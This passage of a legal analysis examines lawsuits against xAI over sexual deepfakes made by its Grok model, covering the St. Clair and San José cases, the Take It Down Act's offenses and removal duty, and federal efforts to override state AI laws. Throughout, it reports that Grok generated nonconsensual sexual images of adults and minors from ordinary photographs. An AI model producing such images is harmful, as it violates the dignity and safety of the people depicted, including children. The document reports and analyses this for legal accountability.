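St. Clair sued in a New York state court in January, calling Grok a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed", and xAI quickly moved the case to federal court. The company also sued her in Texas, because its terms of service require users to bring their claims there. The federal judge in New York refused to grant her an emergency order but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant an injunction, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). The court later decided to transfer her case to Texas. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer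 Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July the judge declined to halt the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene. xAI has continued its own suit, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

xAI tried the same approach against a proposed class action in San José, California, in which four people are suing under pseudonyms. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three of them posted ordinary photographs on X in the first days of January and found altered versions within a day or two. The company says that they accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. Their lawyers reply that xAI has not proved what each of them saw. One plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.

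The judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had also let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms. Both rulings help the plaintiffs, but they do not show whether xAI is liable.

The fourth plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe, may present the clearest test of Section 230. She alleges that her father used Grok to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual ones. Nobody shared the results on X, and there is no allegation that she used X. xAI therefore cannot defend against her claim by saying that it merely hosted a user's post, and has to defend generating the pictures.

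Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another suit in California in March over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. Miller (2026) called it a possible test of Section 230 in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. The law firm Lieff Cabraser has also filed an amended class action that accuses xAI of obstructing a police investigation and adds Stability AI, another developer of image models, as a defendant. A further proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive pictures it has already made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs proved that, xAI would find it hard to call those pictures somebody else's content.

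The Texas clause should not help xAI against the states, because an attorney general who sues to enforce state law has not agreed to X's terms. A federal trial judge's decision on Section 230 would not bind the state courts in Richmond, Portland or Santa Fe, but those courts would probably read it closely.

### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. It made publishing nonconsensual intimate images a federal crime from that day, so the ban was already in force when Grok's images spread. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images.

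For a fabricated image of an adult, a federal prosecutor has to prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent;
- it shows something that the person had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For an image of a minor the maximum is three years, and the prosecutor has to prove an intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish an image can also be a crime.

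The Act reaches further than Arizona's intimate-image law in one respect, because actual harm to an adult is enough even if the defendant did not intend it. But the picture must be realistic and show uncovered intimate parts or sexual activity, so the Act does not cover ordinary bikini pictures. A prosecutor would also have to show that xAI *knowingly* published a particular picture. Section 230 would not block the prosecution, because its exception for federal crimes covers these offenses.

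The removal duty is easier to apply to a company. A person shown in an intimate image, or someone acting for her, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the picture and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must then take the picture down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, which clearly includes X. It is less clear whether the separate Grok app qualifies, since people mostly use it in private.

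This would have helped some of the women who complained to X in January and got no answer, but only those whose pictures were explicit enough.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general cannot enforce it, and the people in the pictures cannot sue under it. No known Commission case against X or xAI under the Act had become public by early December 2026.

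The Take It Down Act does not expressly override state law. Its criminal provisions leave other relevant laws in place, and a platform can remove pictures within 48 hours while obeying a state law against deceiving consumers. xAI might argue that a stricter state law, such as Minnesota's ban on nudification, conflicts with the balance Congress chose. But Congress often sets a minimum and lets states go further, and a company can comply with both laws by refusing to make the pictures.

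### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, about two weeks before the surge of Grok images. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

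The order makes a narrow exception for child safety. It directed the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but leave lawful state protections for children in place. The exception does not expressly limit what the Justice Department's task force can challenge, and it does not mention intimate images of adults, who made up most of the people in Grok's pictures.

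Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico are relatively safe from the order because they are suing under consumer-protection laws that apply to every business. Minnesota's ban is much more exposed, since it deals specifically with AI tools and covers adults as well as children. The Justice Department has already supported xAI's arguments against the ban.

Congress has been reluctant to pass the limits on state AI laws that the administration wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ban on enforcing many of those laws, and supporters failed to get a similar measure into the annual defense bill that December. No federal law overriding the states' powers over AI companies is known to have passed by early December 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, by contrast, tried to pass a bill that would have denied AI companies Section 230's protection for content their systems generate.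 Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. They would let states keep enforcing general laws that prevent fraud or protect children and consumers, and most of the suits against xAI should fall under that exception. But they would stop states from penalizing an AI developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model. If Congress adopted that rule, xAI would have a new reason to argue that its users, not Grok, made the pictures.
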